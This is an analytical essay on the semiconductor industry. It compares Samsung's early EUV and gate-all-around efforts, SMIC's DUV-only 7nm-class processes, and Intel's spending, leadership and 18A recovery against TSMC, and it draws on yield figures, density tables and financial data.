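Samsung was the first company to use EUV in production. It announced on 18 October 2018 that it had started making wafers on a 7nm process with EUV, and promised better yields because the process needed far fewer layers (Samsung, 2018). The announcement came at least five months before TSMC used EUV in volume production.

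Samsung's head start didn't put it ahead in chips. McLellan (2018) explains in *And Then There Were Three* that TSMC's DUV-only 7nm process was already in volume production, and that AMD chose TSMC for its future processors when GlobalFoundries dropped out. Customers were also in no hurry to adopt EUV. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process.

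Samsung tried to get ahead again at 3nm, this time with a new kind of transistor called gate-all-around. The gate in a fin transistor covers three sides of the fin. In the new design, current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This gives the gate better control over the current, but the structure is hard to make. The factory grows alternating layers of two materials, etches one of them away so that the sheets hang free, and then fills the narrow gaps with gate material.

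Samsung (2022) announced the start of 3nm production with this structure on 30 June 2022, calling it a world first. Compared with 5nm, it promised up to 45 per cent less power use, 23 per cent more performance and 16 per cent less area. TSMC kept fins for its 3nm process and switched to the new structure only at 2nm.

Reported yields were very poor for a long time:

| Date | Samsung process | Reported yield |
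|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 3nm | Below 10% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 3nm | About 20% |
| May 2025 | 3nm | About 50% |
| August 2026 | 2nm | About 55% |

The 2024 figures come from a Korean newspaper report summarised in TrendForce's *Samsung Must Boost AI Processor Yields* (2024), which adds that mass production generally needs a yield of about 60 per cent. The May 2025 figure also comes from the Korean press, and the same report put TSMC's 3nm yield above 90 per cent, according to SamMobile (2025). These figures are less precise than they look, because a yield is hard to interpret without the size of the chip and Samsung had two versions of 3nm. Farooqui's *Here's how shockingly bad Samsung's 3nm yields currently are* (2024) reports that yields of the first version had improved considerably by November 2024, while those of the second were at a third of their target.

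If the 2025 yields of 50 per cent at Samsung and 90 per cent at TSMC refer to chips of the same size, the yield formula gives an average of 0.69 fatal defects per chip at Samsung and 0.11 at TSMC. Samsung's defect density was then more than six times as high. The ratio between the two companies' yields grows with chip size. If the reported yields are for chips of 1 square centimetre, a chip of 6 square centimetres would yield 53 per cent at TSMC (0.9 to the sixth power) and less than 2 per cent at Samsung.

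Even Samsung's 3nm phone chips were scarce. Its first 3nm smartphone processor, the Exynos 2500, appeared in the summer of 2025, three years after the company had announced 3nm production. TechInsights' *Samsung Foundry Challenges Limit Exynos 2500 to Flip 7* (2025) attributes the chip's use in only one phone to problems at the foundry. Samsung had used Qualcomm processors in its main Galaxy S25 phones instead. DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that a growing number of outside customers were leaving for TSMC after failed test runs.

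Samsung's foundry business lost billions of dollars a year from 2022 on, according to Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years*. By August 2026 TSMC's foundry revenue was about eleven times Samsung's. Samsung's position has nevertheless improved since its worst years. It has been mass-producing 2nm chips since 2025 and has a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, although Tesla's chip has reportedly been delayed by about six months. Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, reports that Amazon and Google are also considering Samsung, and the title suggests that part of its appeal is TSMC's limited capacity. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that a broader comeback depends on competitive yields at Samsung's Texas factory.

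Samsung adopted EUV before Intel and still fell further behind TSMC, which counts against the idea that Intel would have kept its lead by adopting it sooner. But Samsung's worst yields came four years after it adopted EUV, with a new transistor, so they don't show that adopting EUV early was a mistake. Samsung may also have taken the risk on the transistor because it was already behind. With its customer base, TSMC had less to gain from being first and more to lose if the process failed.

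### SMIC took the DUV route

SMIC could use only DUV, so its case is the closest to a test of how far DUV can go. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from taking apart Huawei's phones.

In September 2023 TechInsights examined the Mate 60 Pro and found a processor made on SMIC's second 7nm-class process, called N+2. The chip measured 107 square millimetres, and its features were clearly smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process but larger than those of a 5nm process. This was about five years after TSMC's first 7nm chips. SMIC's next version, N+3, turned up in the Mate 80 phones at the end of 2025. Ahmad and Wagner cut through one of these chips and compared it with a chip made on N6, TSMC's improved 7nm process with some EUV layers:

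| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Intel 10nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm | 54nm |
| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm | 272nm |
| Minimum metal pitch | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm | 36nm |
| Patterning of the finest wires | Double | Quadruple | Double | Quadruple |
| Transistor density (millions per mm²) | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 | 100.8 |

N+2's density follows from its cell size, assuming SMIC arranged the cells as it does at N+3, and its patterning follows from the metal pitch.

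N+3 is 12 per cent denser than the process that Intel struggled with, and its finest wires are closer together. Like Intel, SMIC used quadruple patterning for those wires, placed contacts over the active gate and left a single dummy gate between cells. Three wires in the layer above fit over every two gates (3 × 38 = 2 × 57), an awkward ratio that Intel also used at 10nm. TSMC used the same ratio in its successful 5nm processes, so the ratio alone can't explain Intel's difficulties.

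SMIC seems not to have used cobalt in its finest wires. Ahmad and Wagner describe them as copper, whereas Intel combined cobalt with quadruple patterning, so outsiders couldn't tell which of the two had caused its trouble. SMIC's chips show that a factory can print wires this fine with DUV and fill them with copper. If SMIC also had a good yield, suspicion would shift towards cobalt, but a teardown can't reveal the yield because the chips that failed never left the factory.

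The images do show irregularities in the finest wires. Their widths alternate between about 21.5nm and 24nm, the kind of variation that two rounds of spacers produce, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the looser layers. Tom's Hardware reported that Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, expected "significant yield challenges" from such tightly spaced wires. SMIC's success also doesn't show that Intel could have done the same in 2016, because SMIC was working about a decade after Intel had fixed its design, with newer machines and the knowledge that other companies had succeeded.

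SMIC doesn't publish yields or wafer costs for these processes, and there are no reliable outside figures. Ahmad and Wagner infer from the chip's structure that N+3 matches N6 in density but not in maturity or cost, because it needs more masks and tighter alignment.

SMIC's finances don't settle the matter. Its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its net profit nearly tripled to $479 million (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue then rose to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But these figures cover all of SMIC's products, including many made on older nodes, and Chinese customers who cannot use TSMC will pay prices that buyers in an open market would not. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves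 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe manufacturing capacity as a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Low yields could be part of the reason, since a factory that loses half its chips needs twice as many wafers to fill an order.

High density did not bring high performance. Huawei's new processor performs about as well as those in leading Android phones from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more work on whole-number calculations than Huawei's fastest core, while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs and part from Apple's access to TSMC's newer processes, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

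By 2026 SMIC had reached a process between 7nm and 5nm. TechInsights found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that N+3 was significantly less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, the first of which dates from 2020. Density rose by about 22 per cent from N+2 to N+3, which took a little over two years. At that rate it would take almost eight years to double. Despite its delays, Intel increased density between 14nm and 10nm at a rate equivalent to doubling every 3.5 years.

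Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could take a further step without EUV, to about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which by their estimate would match TSMC's 5nm. SMIC would have to tighten its gate pitch to the 54nm that Intel used at 10nm and would probably need quadruple patterning in at least one more wiring layer. They consider each change plausible alone but expect the combination to take longer than SMIC's last step and leave less room for error.

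## What Intel's research budget bought

Intel did not run short of money, as GlobalFoundries did, and it could buy EUV machines, which SMIC could not. *How Intel Financialized and Lost Leadership in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Lazonick and Hopkins's paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), puts Intel's research and development spending at $53 billion from 2011 to 2015 and $66 billion from 2016 to 2020, based on the company's annual filings. Intel started production on two nodes, 22nm and 14nm, in the first period, but brought only 10nm into volume production in the second, when it spent a quarter more.

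TSMC spent far less:

| Year | Intel research spending ($ billion) | TSMC research spending ($ billion) | Intel ÷ TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13.5 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 2019 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 13.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2021 | 15.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 2024 | 16.5 | 6.4 | 2.6 |

Intel's figures for 2018 to 2020 come from its annual filing, which CapEdge reproduces. TSMC, which reports in Taiwan dollars, spent NT$91.4 billion on research in 2019 and NT$109.5 billion in 2020. Taiwan News gives the 2019 figure as $2.96 billion, 4 per cent more than in 2018. The 2021 figures are from the research firm IC Insights, as published by Semiconductor Digest.

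In 2018, Intel's research budget was almost five times TSMC's, though the two budgets paid for different things. That year, TSMC's 7nm process reached volume production and Intel postponed 10nm again.

### What each total covers

Intel designs processors as well as making them. TechSpot points out that TSMC designs no chips; its customers do that at their own expense. One of them, Nvidia, spent $12.5 billion on research in 2024. Adding TSMC's $6.4 billion gives $18.9 billion, more than Intel's whole budget. Nvidia's products differ from Intel's, so this sum isn't a fair comparison either, but it shows how much chip design can cost.

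Intel's research budget also paid for products that failed. The strategy scholar Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, counts at least three failed attempts to expand beyond computer processors, into graphics, phone and AI chips. Intel's accounts don't show how much it spent on research for these attempts, but they show some later losses on failed products. According to its 2024 filing, Intel wrote off $723 million of inventory of Optane, a memory product, in 2022 and took $922 million in charges on inventory of its Gaudi AI chips in 2024.

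Neither Intel's nor TSMC's research total includes research by toolmakers. IC Insights' industry totals also leave out equipment and materials suppliers, universities, government laboratories and industry cooperatives, according to Semiconductor Digest. Chipmakers pay for much of ASML's research when they buy its machines, but they record those purchases as capital spending. In 2020, TSMC spent $17.2 billion on plant and equipment, while Intel reported capital spending of $14.3 billion. Some of this money went on buildings, but TSMC probably paid for more of the toolmakers' research than Intel did, despite its smaller research budget.

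Only about a third of TSMC's research budget pays for people. The parent company spent NT$108.6 billion on research in 2020, including NT$37.4 billion on payroll and NT$29.8 billion on consumables, according to TSMC. Developing a process requires many test wafers, each of which uses up materials and machine time.

### How much went into the manufacturing process

Intel doesn't publish its spending on process research alone. When it changed its accounts in April 2024, it explained that it had previously spread the cost of technology development over all its divisions. It then began to report its factories and process engineers as a separate division, Intel Foundry, whose results it had never published separately before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel’s stock falls after it reveals its nascent foundry business lost $7B* (2024).

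The closest public figure is the division's operating expenses, which were $4.6 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $5.4 billion in 2024. These include administration as well as research, but exclude pay in shares. Intel attributes most of the 2024 increase to investment in process technology, which suggests that process research is a large part of the total.

These expenses equalled 27 per cent of Intel's research budget in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024. If the same shares applied in 2020, Intel spent $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion on its processes that year, while TSMC spent $3.7 billion on all its research. Taipei Times (2020) reported that TSMC had set aside 70 per cent of its 2020 research budget for advanced technologies, or about $2.6 billion of what it eventually spent. On these assumptions, Intel's process budget was between 1.0 and 1.7 times TSMC's, compared with 3.7 times in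 the table.

The estimate is rough. Intel's share may have been lower before 2021, because Gelsinger increased spending on process development after he arrived. The estimate also excludes stock-based pay, which would raise Intel's figure. Still, what Intel counts as research may largely explain why TSMC seems, from the company totals, to have won on a much smaller research budget. By 2024 TSMC's research budget was larger than all of Intel Foundry's operating expenses.

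Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, estimates that the research needed to take a future "7A" (0.7nm) process to its first finished product design will cost just under $10 billion if present trends continue. He says this cost has been growing by close to 30 per cent per node. If 7A comes six nodes after 7nm, and costs grew at that rate throughout, a process of the 7nm generation, which includes Intel's 10nm, would have cost about $2 billion (10 ÷ 1.3⁶). Intel could have paid for several such programmes out of the $66 billion it spent on R&D from 2016 to 2020, although the estimate excludes the years of fixing yields that followed the first product design.

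Both estimates suggest that Intel had enough money for the process. After the delays, it spent even more freely. SemiAnalysis' *Intel Is Throwing The Kitchen Sink* quotes Intel's leaders as saying they had given Kelleher, the head of technology development, "an unlimited budget".

### Share buybacks

The best-known financial explanation is that Intel spent on its own shares what it should have spent on its factories. A company that buys back shares returns cash to the shareholders who sell, and usually raises the price of the shares that remain. Lazonick and Hopkins set these payments beside Intel's investment:

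| | 2011–2015 ($ billion) | 2016–2020 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 53 | 66 |
| Plant and equipment | 50 | 67 |
| Share buybacks | 36 | 45 |
| Dividends | 22 | 27 |

In the first period, Intel's buybacks and dividends came to 102 per cent of its net income. Intel could still invest, because a company deducts research spending before it calculates net income, so the research was already paid for. It also deducts depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its factories, which uses no cash in the year it is recorded. From 2011 to 2020, Intel spent $117 billion on plant and equipment, $30 billion more than its depreciation of $87 billion. The $57 billion it raised by borrowing and by selling shares, mostly to its employees, easily covered the difference.

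Lazonick and Hopkins accept that the money Intel "wasted on buybacks" had not so far limited its investment in chipmaking. Their complaint is about what they call organisational learning, a company's ability to combine the skills of thousands of people into a working process. They argue that executives paid in shares had an incentive to raise the share price and in time also lost the ability to manage difficult technical work. Krzanich received $40 million in 2017, 79 per cent of it from shares and options.

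The article's own figures make this an unlikely explanation for the 10nm delay. Grove, who ran Intel during its rise in the 1990s, received 90 per cent of his pay that way, and his successor, Barrett, 98 per cent in his first year. Intel was leading the industry at the time. Buybacks peaked at $14.3 billion in 2011, the year Intel started production at 22nm. On average, they were much lower under Krzanich, when 10nm went wrong, than under Swan, who took over after most of the damage was done.

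Over the decade to 2020, TSMC distributed half of its net income as dividends, 1.4 times Intel's rate. It did not buy back shares to support their price, the practice Lazonick and Hopkins object to. But if giving money to shareholders were enough to weaken a company's engineering, TSMC's should have suffered too.

Rumelt calls the buyback explanation "basically wrongheaded". Patel and colleagues take it more seriously. They say Intel under Swan spent more than $36 billion on buybacks and $38 billion on its factories and equipment, which they call malpractice for a company that was losing market share. Five-year capital spending rose from $50 billion to $67 billion, although Patel and colleagues also accuse Krzanich, Swan and the board of cutting it. Intel did not cut research spending either. Its filing shows a rise of just over 1 per cent in 2020. IC Insights had at first estimated a 4 per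 cent fall, as TechPowerUp reported.

Buybacks may still have hurt Intel by using up money that would have helped it later. When the company tried to rebuild its factories in the 2020s, it needed outside investors and government grants. That explains why the delays were so expensive to recover from, but not why the 10nm wafers had too many defects.

### Leaders and culture

Patel and colleagues trace the trouble to 2005, when the board chose Otellini, the first Intel chief executive without an engineering background, over more technical candidates. They write that employees under Grove argued fiercely but backed their views with data, while under Otellini departments became rival fiefdoms and political power counted for more than technical judgement. They blame Krzanich for making this worse and the board for tolerating it. By their count, seven of the board's eleven members in 2024 had no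 relevant experience in the chip industry.

Otellini's record at the factories doesn't fit this account very well. Intel kept to its two-year schedule through 22nm while he was in charge, and had the fin transistor years before the foundries. The 10nm process failed under Krzanich, an engineer. A culture can take years to decay, so Otellini might have caused damage that only became visible later. But an explanation that allows for such a long delay can account for almost any result, and hindsight may color former employees' descriptions of the decline.

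The board's composition in 2024 is also poor evidence about decisions made around 2014, though some directors served for much of that time. Rumelt agrees that generalists filled the board but says this wasn't the central issue. Patel and colleagues add that Intel's workforce shrank in four of the seven years from 2013 to 2020. The total includes salespeople, chip designers and employees of businesses that Intel closed or sold, so it doesn't show whether Intel lost process engineers, whose departure would have mattered a great deal.

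The evidence about particular decisions is better than the evidence about culture. Intel combined several untried techniques in one node, prepared no fallback and kept promising dates that it then missed. Its managers could have decided otherwise whatever the company's culture. It is harder to show that better-qualified directors would have made them change course, since even Intel's technical specialists were confident in quadruple patterning in 2012.

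### Habits that the lead had hidden

Intel's own managers provided some of the most specific evidence in 2023, when they explained why the factories would start charging the product divisions. *Rebuilding Intel* (Patel and Xie, 2023) quotes several of them. Jason Grebe, who ran corporate planning, said Intel rushed two to three times as much material as its peers, which reduced its output by an estimated 8 to 10 per cent. When a factory pushes an urgent batch of wafers, called a hot lot, ahead of the others, machines stand idle waiting for it.

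Designers also sent many more revised versions of a chip to the factory. Each revision, or stepping, needs new masks and new test wafers. The server processor Sapphire Rapids took 12 steppings, while AMD usually needs two or three for a comparable chip. Patel and Xie heard rumours from former employees that some teams would rather order a rush sample and look for mistakes in it than finish their simulations. Intel didn't charge teams directly for these samples, so ordering one made sense for the team even if it slowed the factory.

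Unlike most stories about Intel's culture, these claims include figures and come from people with access to the data. But those people were managers promoting a reform that was supposed to save billions of dollars, and the comparison with other companies is Intel's own estimate. The figures also date from years after 10nm went wrong. If Intel had the same habits in 2011, they did not stop it from leading the industry. Patel and Xie argue that the lead hid the waste, which is plausible. In that case, the waste helps more to explain why losing the lead hurt Intel so much than to explain how Intel lost it.

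Rumelt thinks Intel failed because it had organised itself so well for one task, which would also explain why the same organisation had succeeded at 22nm. Intel designed its own processors, wrote much of its own design software and set its own strict layout rules. Its designers and process engineers could solve problems together, and it could introduce new materials and transistors before anyone else. He estimates that Intel stayed about 18 months ahead of its competitors from 1990 to 2009.

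The same arrangement became a weakness when chipmakers needed more outside help. EUV required close work with ASML and suppliers of design software, and Intel's private tools and rules made this harder. Rumelt also attributes Intel's 7nm trouble partly to mask defects caused by these in-house methods. He cites no source for this, and Swan never said what the defect was. Intel's later change of course is consistent with Rumelt's account, however. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel's leadership told investors that the company was drawing on toolmakers' expertise and moving to industry-standard design tools.

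Rumelt's account explains the 7nm delay better than the 10nm delay. Intel's specialists had always done work like quadruple patterning and cobalt wiring in-house, and strict layout rules should have helped. If the organisation stayed the same and only the task became harder, then physical difficulty partly explains the 10nm delay. Rumelt also needs to explain why Intel found collaboration with ASML so difficult when it had worked with the company since the 1990s and owned a stake in it.

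### What TSMC learned from its customers

A foundry manufactures many more designs than a company that makes only its own. TSMC made 11,617 products for 510 customers in 2020, using 281 processes. Different layouts put different demands on a process, so one customer's chip may immediately expose a weakness that another's never would.

The number of customers can't be the whole explanation. TSMC also had many customers in the years when it trailed Intel, and GlobalFoundries had many before it gave up on leading-edge chips. Intel led for about two decades with hardly any customer but itself. Most of those 281 processes are also older ones, and engineers learn little about leading-edge problems from their products.

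Production volume fits the timing better. Patel and Xie report that TSMC went from nothing to 50,000 wafers a month within six months at both 7nm and 5nm, while Intel's Ice Lake and Sapphire Rapids ramped up very slowly. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose yields vary by about 5 percentage points from wafer to wafer. To be reasonably sure that a change has raised the average by 1 point, an engineer needs roughly 200 wafers with the change and 200 without it. A factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts those 400 in about six hours, while one that starts 1,000 a month needs twelve days. Both still have to wait for the wafers to be finished, but the larger factory can test many more changes at once.

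Much of TSMC's volume came from Apple, which accounted for 22 per cent of its revenue in 2018 and 25 per cent in 2020. Apple had relied on Samsung to make its iPhone chips until the two companies became rivals in smartphones, and then spent more than five years moving the work to TSMC. Otellini had turned down Apple's request for Intel to make a processor for the iPhone. From 2011 to 2015, according to INET, Intel was again a candidate to make Apple's chips. Otellini's refusal is probably the strongest case against Intel's leadership, because it links a particular decision to the volume its factories later lacked.

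Still, Samsung made Apple's chips from 2007 without overtaking Intel, so large phone orders alone were not enough. High volume also results partly from good yields, which Intel's 10nm process did not have.

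## Intel's recovery: the 18A and 14A processes

Intel replaced its chief executive in 2021 and 2025, spent heavily on factories and moved to transistors that are harder to make than those in its 10nm process. Its record since 2021 is therefore a test of the two simplest explanations for its decline. If physics alone had stopped Intel, it should have remained stuck, because every later node is harder. New managers with plenty of money should have closed the gap quickly if the only problem was management.

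Intel brought its 18A process into volume production in late 2025, at about the same time as TSMC's 2nm process. But 18A has a lower transistor density than TSMC's process, and a year later Intel's foundry was still losing almost $2 billion a quarter.

How quickly Intel could recover depended on how long a process takes to develop. Intel froze the design rules of its 14nm process about three years before production, so Gelsinger, who arrived in early 2021, could hardly have changed a whole process before 2024.

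### Five nodes in four years

In July 2021 Gelsinger promised five nodes in four years:

| Process | Date planned in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 2021 | On sale in late 2021 |
| Intel 4 | Second half of 2022 | First processor in December 2023 |
| Intel 3 | Second half of 2023 | Server processors from mid-2024 |
| 20A | 2024 | Cancelled in September 2024 |
| 18A | 2025 | Volume production in late 2025 |

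Intel's slogan, "five nodes in four years", overstated the pace of its plan. Intel 7 was a new name for the refined 10nm process, Intel 3 was a refined Intel 4, and 18A was a refined 20A. Intel therefore planned two new generations in four years, still faster than the industry's usual three years per node. It also counted a node as delivered once the process was ready for manufacturing, which could be a year or more before customers could buy a chip.

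Most of these nodes stayed at low volume. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan, who took over in March 2025, and finance chief David Zinsner reported in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that EUV wafers rose from under 1 per cent of Intel's output in 2023 to just over 10 per cent in 2025, four years into the plan.

20A was meant to introduce the new transistor and power wiring that 18A now uses. Intel cancelled 20A before any product shipped, saying that 18A was progressing well enough to skip it, and expected to save more than half a billion dollars. Outside manufacturers made the processors that Intel had planned for 20A. Intel had good reason to present the cancellation favourably, and skipping the node may have hurt the company. TSMC had used its 10nm process largely as practice for 7nm, and Intel gave up the chance to practise on 20A in production.

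Still, Intel dropped a node early and had another factory make the product, whereas with 10nm in the 2010s it kept promising new dates for a process that had no substitute.

### Two new techniques

18A is Intel's first process with gate-all-around transistors, the design that gave Samsung so much trouble at 3nm. Intel calls its version RibbonFET.

The other new technique is backside power. In an ordinary chip, the wires that supply power and the wires that carry signals share the layers above the transistors. Power enters at the top and passes down through all of them, losing voltage on the way, and its wires take up room that signals could use. Intel moved the power wires to the other side of the wafer:

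1. The factory builds the transistors and the signal wiring as usual.
2. It bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, which acts as a support.
3. It grinds and etches away nearly all the silicon behind the transistors.
4. It makes tiny vertical connections to the transistors from the back and adds thick power wires there.

This makes the voltage steadier and relieves the crowding on the front. But the silicon that the factory grinds away used to spread heat, and the transistors now sit between two stacks of wiring, so they are harder to cool. Roach (2026), in *Intel's performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production*, reports that 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, cuts thermal resistance by 40 per cent and raises performance by 9 per cent at the same power. The Chinese finance site 中财网's *英特尔18A良率提升成本下降 获微软订单股价反弹* (2026) puts the thermal improvement at 20 to 40 per cent.

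TSMC has again spread the new techniques over more nodes than Intel. It introduced gate-all-around transistors at 2nm and scheduled backside power for its next process, A16, in the second half of 2026. In January 2026 Zinsner called Intel the only manufacturer selling chips with both.

Intel reduced the risk of combining a new transistor and backside power in one node by testing backside power separately first. The 2023 test chip used the fin transistors Intel already knew how to make, so if it had failed, the engineers would have known that the new transistor was not to blame. At 10nm, by contrast, Intel had made the mistake of introducing quadruple patterning and cobalt wires in the same two layers.

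Intel also set a lower density target for 18A than it had for 10nm. By its own figures, 18A is 30 per cent denser than Intel 3, while 10nm was supposed to be 2.7 times as dense as 14nm. The finest wires on 18A have a pitch of 32nm, which a single EUV exposure can print, since the limit is about 29nm with a k1 of 0.35. TSMC's 2nm process has a pitch of about 26nm, which requires either a second exposure or a k1 of about 0.32. In the 10nm generation, Intel went past the limit of double patterning while TSMC stayed within it. Backside power made the looser pitch on 18A easier for Intel to adopt, because it moves the power wires off the front of the chip.

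So physics alone cannot have been the obstacle, because Intel made two difficult techniques work, one of them before anyone else. But it had advantages that it lacked in 2016. Other companies had spent years making EUV machines reliable, and 18A avoids the quadruple-patterned wires that probably did the most damage at 10nm.

### From poor yields to 70 per cent

Intel published no yield figure for 18A until late 2026, so most of the record consists of comparisons with targets that outsiders cannot see:

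| Date | What was reported about 18A yields |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Poor, as Tan recalled later |
| January 2026 | In line with Intel's plans, but "still below where I want them to be" |
| April 2026 | Ahead of Intel's projections |
| Early July 2026 | Variation between wafers reportedly fixed |
| Mid-July 2026 | 85 per cent, according to a bank's note |
| Late July 2026 | Still ahead of expectations |
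| November 2026 | 70 per cent |

Tan himself made the statements from January, April and late July. The report about variation between wafers comes from Shilov's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (2026). A few days later, TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026) reported that analysts at BlueFin Research Partners thought Intel had overcome its yield problem. Variation between wafers is a particular problem for a company with customers waiting, because even with a good average yield, it can't predict how many working chips the next batch will contain.

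Tan gave the 70 per cent figure in November, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. He didn't define it. 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) lists three possible meanings:

- functional yield, the share of chips that pass basic electrical and functional tests
- parametric yield, the share that also meet the targets for speed and power
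- the share that Intel can actually sell

The industry usually means functional yield, and 快科技 assumes that Tan did too.

The 85 per cent figure is less well sourced. TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) traces it to a research note by the bank KeyBanc, which two online users passed on and the site Wccftech then reported. According to the same rumour, Intel was winning orders from AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI. It is unclear what the bank was counting.

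Both numbers could be right if they refer to different chips. By the yield formula, a 70 per cent yield means an average of 0.36 fatal defects per chip, and 85 per cent means 0.16. The same process would produce both yields if the bank's chip had 46 per cent of the area of Tan's. Counting chips with a faulty core that Intel can sell as a cheaper model would also raise the yield figure.

The two figures cannot both be right on the same measure unless yields fell during the autumn, and Intel reported that they rose. 中财网 writes that 18A yields improved by double digits in the third quarter. If that means at least 10 percentage points, and yields did not fall afterwards, the yield at the start of July was 60 per cent or less. If it means at least 10 per cent, the yield was 64 per cent or less. Tan's figure is better to use, even without a definition, because he has access to the data and had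 little reason to understate it.

A yield of 70 per cent is good enough for small chips but would be bad for large ones. If the figure refers to a chip of 1 square centimetre, a chip of 6 square centimetres would yield about 12 per cent (0.7 to the sixth power). Intel has avoided this problem in its first 18A products by using small chips. Panther Lake, the laptop processor that introduced the process, uses it only for the computing module. Clearwater Forest, a server processor with up to 288 cores, combines many small chips in one package.

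There is also some evidence that Intel's design habits have improved. Zinsner said in July that the Core Series 3, another 18A laptop processor, went on sale in its first version, or A-stepping. Sapphire Rapids, a large server processor, had needed 12 versions, though part of the difference is that a cheap laptop chip is much simpler.

### Costs, losses and customers

Hsiao (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 Intel had cut the cost of 18A by 40 per cent, and that its foundry business lost US$1.9 billion that quarter. The cost reduction is relative to the first quarter of the year, according to 中财网.

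In July, however, Tan and Zinsner had already announced that the cost of the main Panther Lake chip had fallen by about 50 per cent since the start of the year. The later figure does not necessarily mean that costs rose again. If the chip cost 100 units in January, averaged 80 over the first quarter and cost 48 by the autumn, its cost fell by 52 per cent from January and 40 per cent from the first quarter. Alternatively, one figure may cover a single product and the other all of 18A.

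Much of the saving probably came from yield. If yield rose from an assumed 50 per cent to 70 per cent, each working chip would cost 29 per cent less at the same wafer cost. Cutting the wafer cost by 16 per cent as well would bring the total saving to 40 per cent. Costs fall quickly on any young process, so a 40 per cent cut doesn't show that 18A chips are cheap compared with TSMC's.

The foundry's losses have been shrinking in relation to its sales:

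| Quarter | Foundry revenue ($ billion) | From outside customers ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) | Loss as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 2.5 | 56% |
| Q1 2026 | 5.4 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 44% |
| Q2 2026 | 5.8 | 0.29 | 2.1 | 36% |
| Q3 2026 | 6.7 | 0.41 | 1.9 | 28% |

Foundry revenue in the third quarter was 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, but it includes sales to Intel's own divisions, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Outside customers supplied only 6 per cent of it. Intel sets the prices its own divisions pay, so the size of the foundry's loss depends partly on those prices. Tan and Zinsner told investors in April that the foundry carries most of the early costs of 18A, and its expenses include the development of 14A. A loss at this stage is normal for a new process, though Intel could bear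 it more easily if it had a customer base like TSMC's.

Demand has also helped Intel recover. The AI boom has left the whole industry short of advanced chips, and Blackwood (2026), in *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*, reports that Intel's data centre sales rose 78 per cent in a year. Full factories spread their fixed costs over more wafers however well they are run, so Intel's yields are better evidence of improved engineering than its financial recovery is.

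Intel signed its first outside customer for 18A only in November 2026. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tan announced the deal at a conference in Austin without naming the customer, and that Intel's chief technology officer later said it was for 18A-P. The deal may not have been the first, because the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would use 18A-P. Reports have also linked Apple to the process, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal. Microsoft's agreement with Intel, announced at about the same time, covers packaging and the purchase of Intel processors, so it doesn't make Microsoft an 18A customer.

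### Against TSMC's 2nm

TSMC started volume production of its 2nm process, N2, in the fourth quarter of 2025, on schedule. The dimensions and densities here are outside estimates:

| | TSMC N2 | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|
| Volume production | Q4 2025 | Q4 2025 |
| Gate pitch | 48nm | 50nm |
| Minimum metal pitch | 26nm | 32nm |
| Transistor density (millions per mm²) | 313 | 238 |
| Area of the smallest memory cell | 0.0175µm² | 0.021µm² |
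| Backside power | No | Yes |

TSMC's process is 32 per cent denser than Intel's, and Intel's memory cell is 20 per cent larger than TSMC's. In the 7nm generation, Intel's process was about 10 per cent denser than TSMC's but came more than a year later. Intel has since caught up on timing but fallen behind on density, roughly as one would expect from a company that now takes smaller steps. However, backside power improves speed, which matters more to a maker of fast processors than to a maker of phone chips.

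The whole industry has also slowed down. From its 10nm process in 2019 to 18A, Intel increased density 2.4-fold in about six years, or one doubling every five years. TSMC increased it 3.4-fold between April 2018 and late 2025, or one doubling every 4.3 years. TSMC is the industry's most successful manufacturer, with the best machines and the most customers, yet it now takes about twice as long to double density as Moore's law allowed. Better management might have let Intel match TSMC's pace, but it could not have restored the pace of Moore's law.

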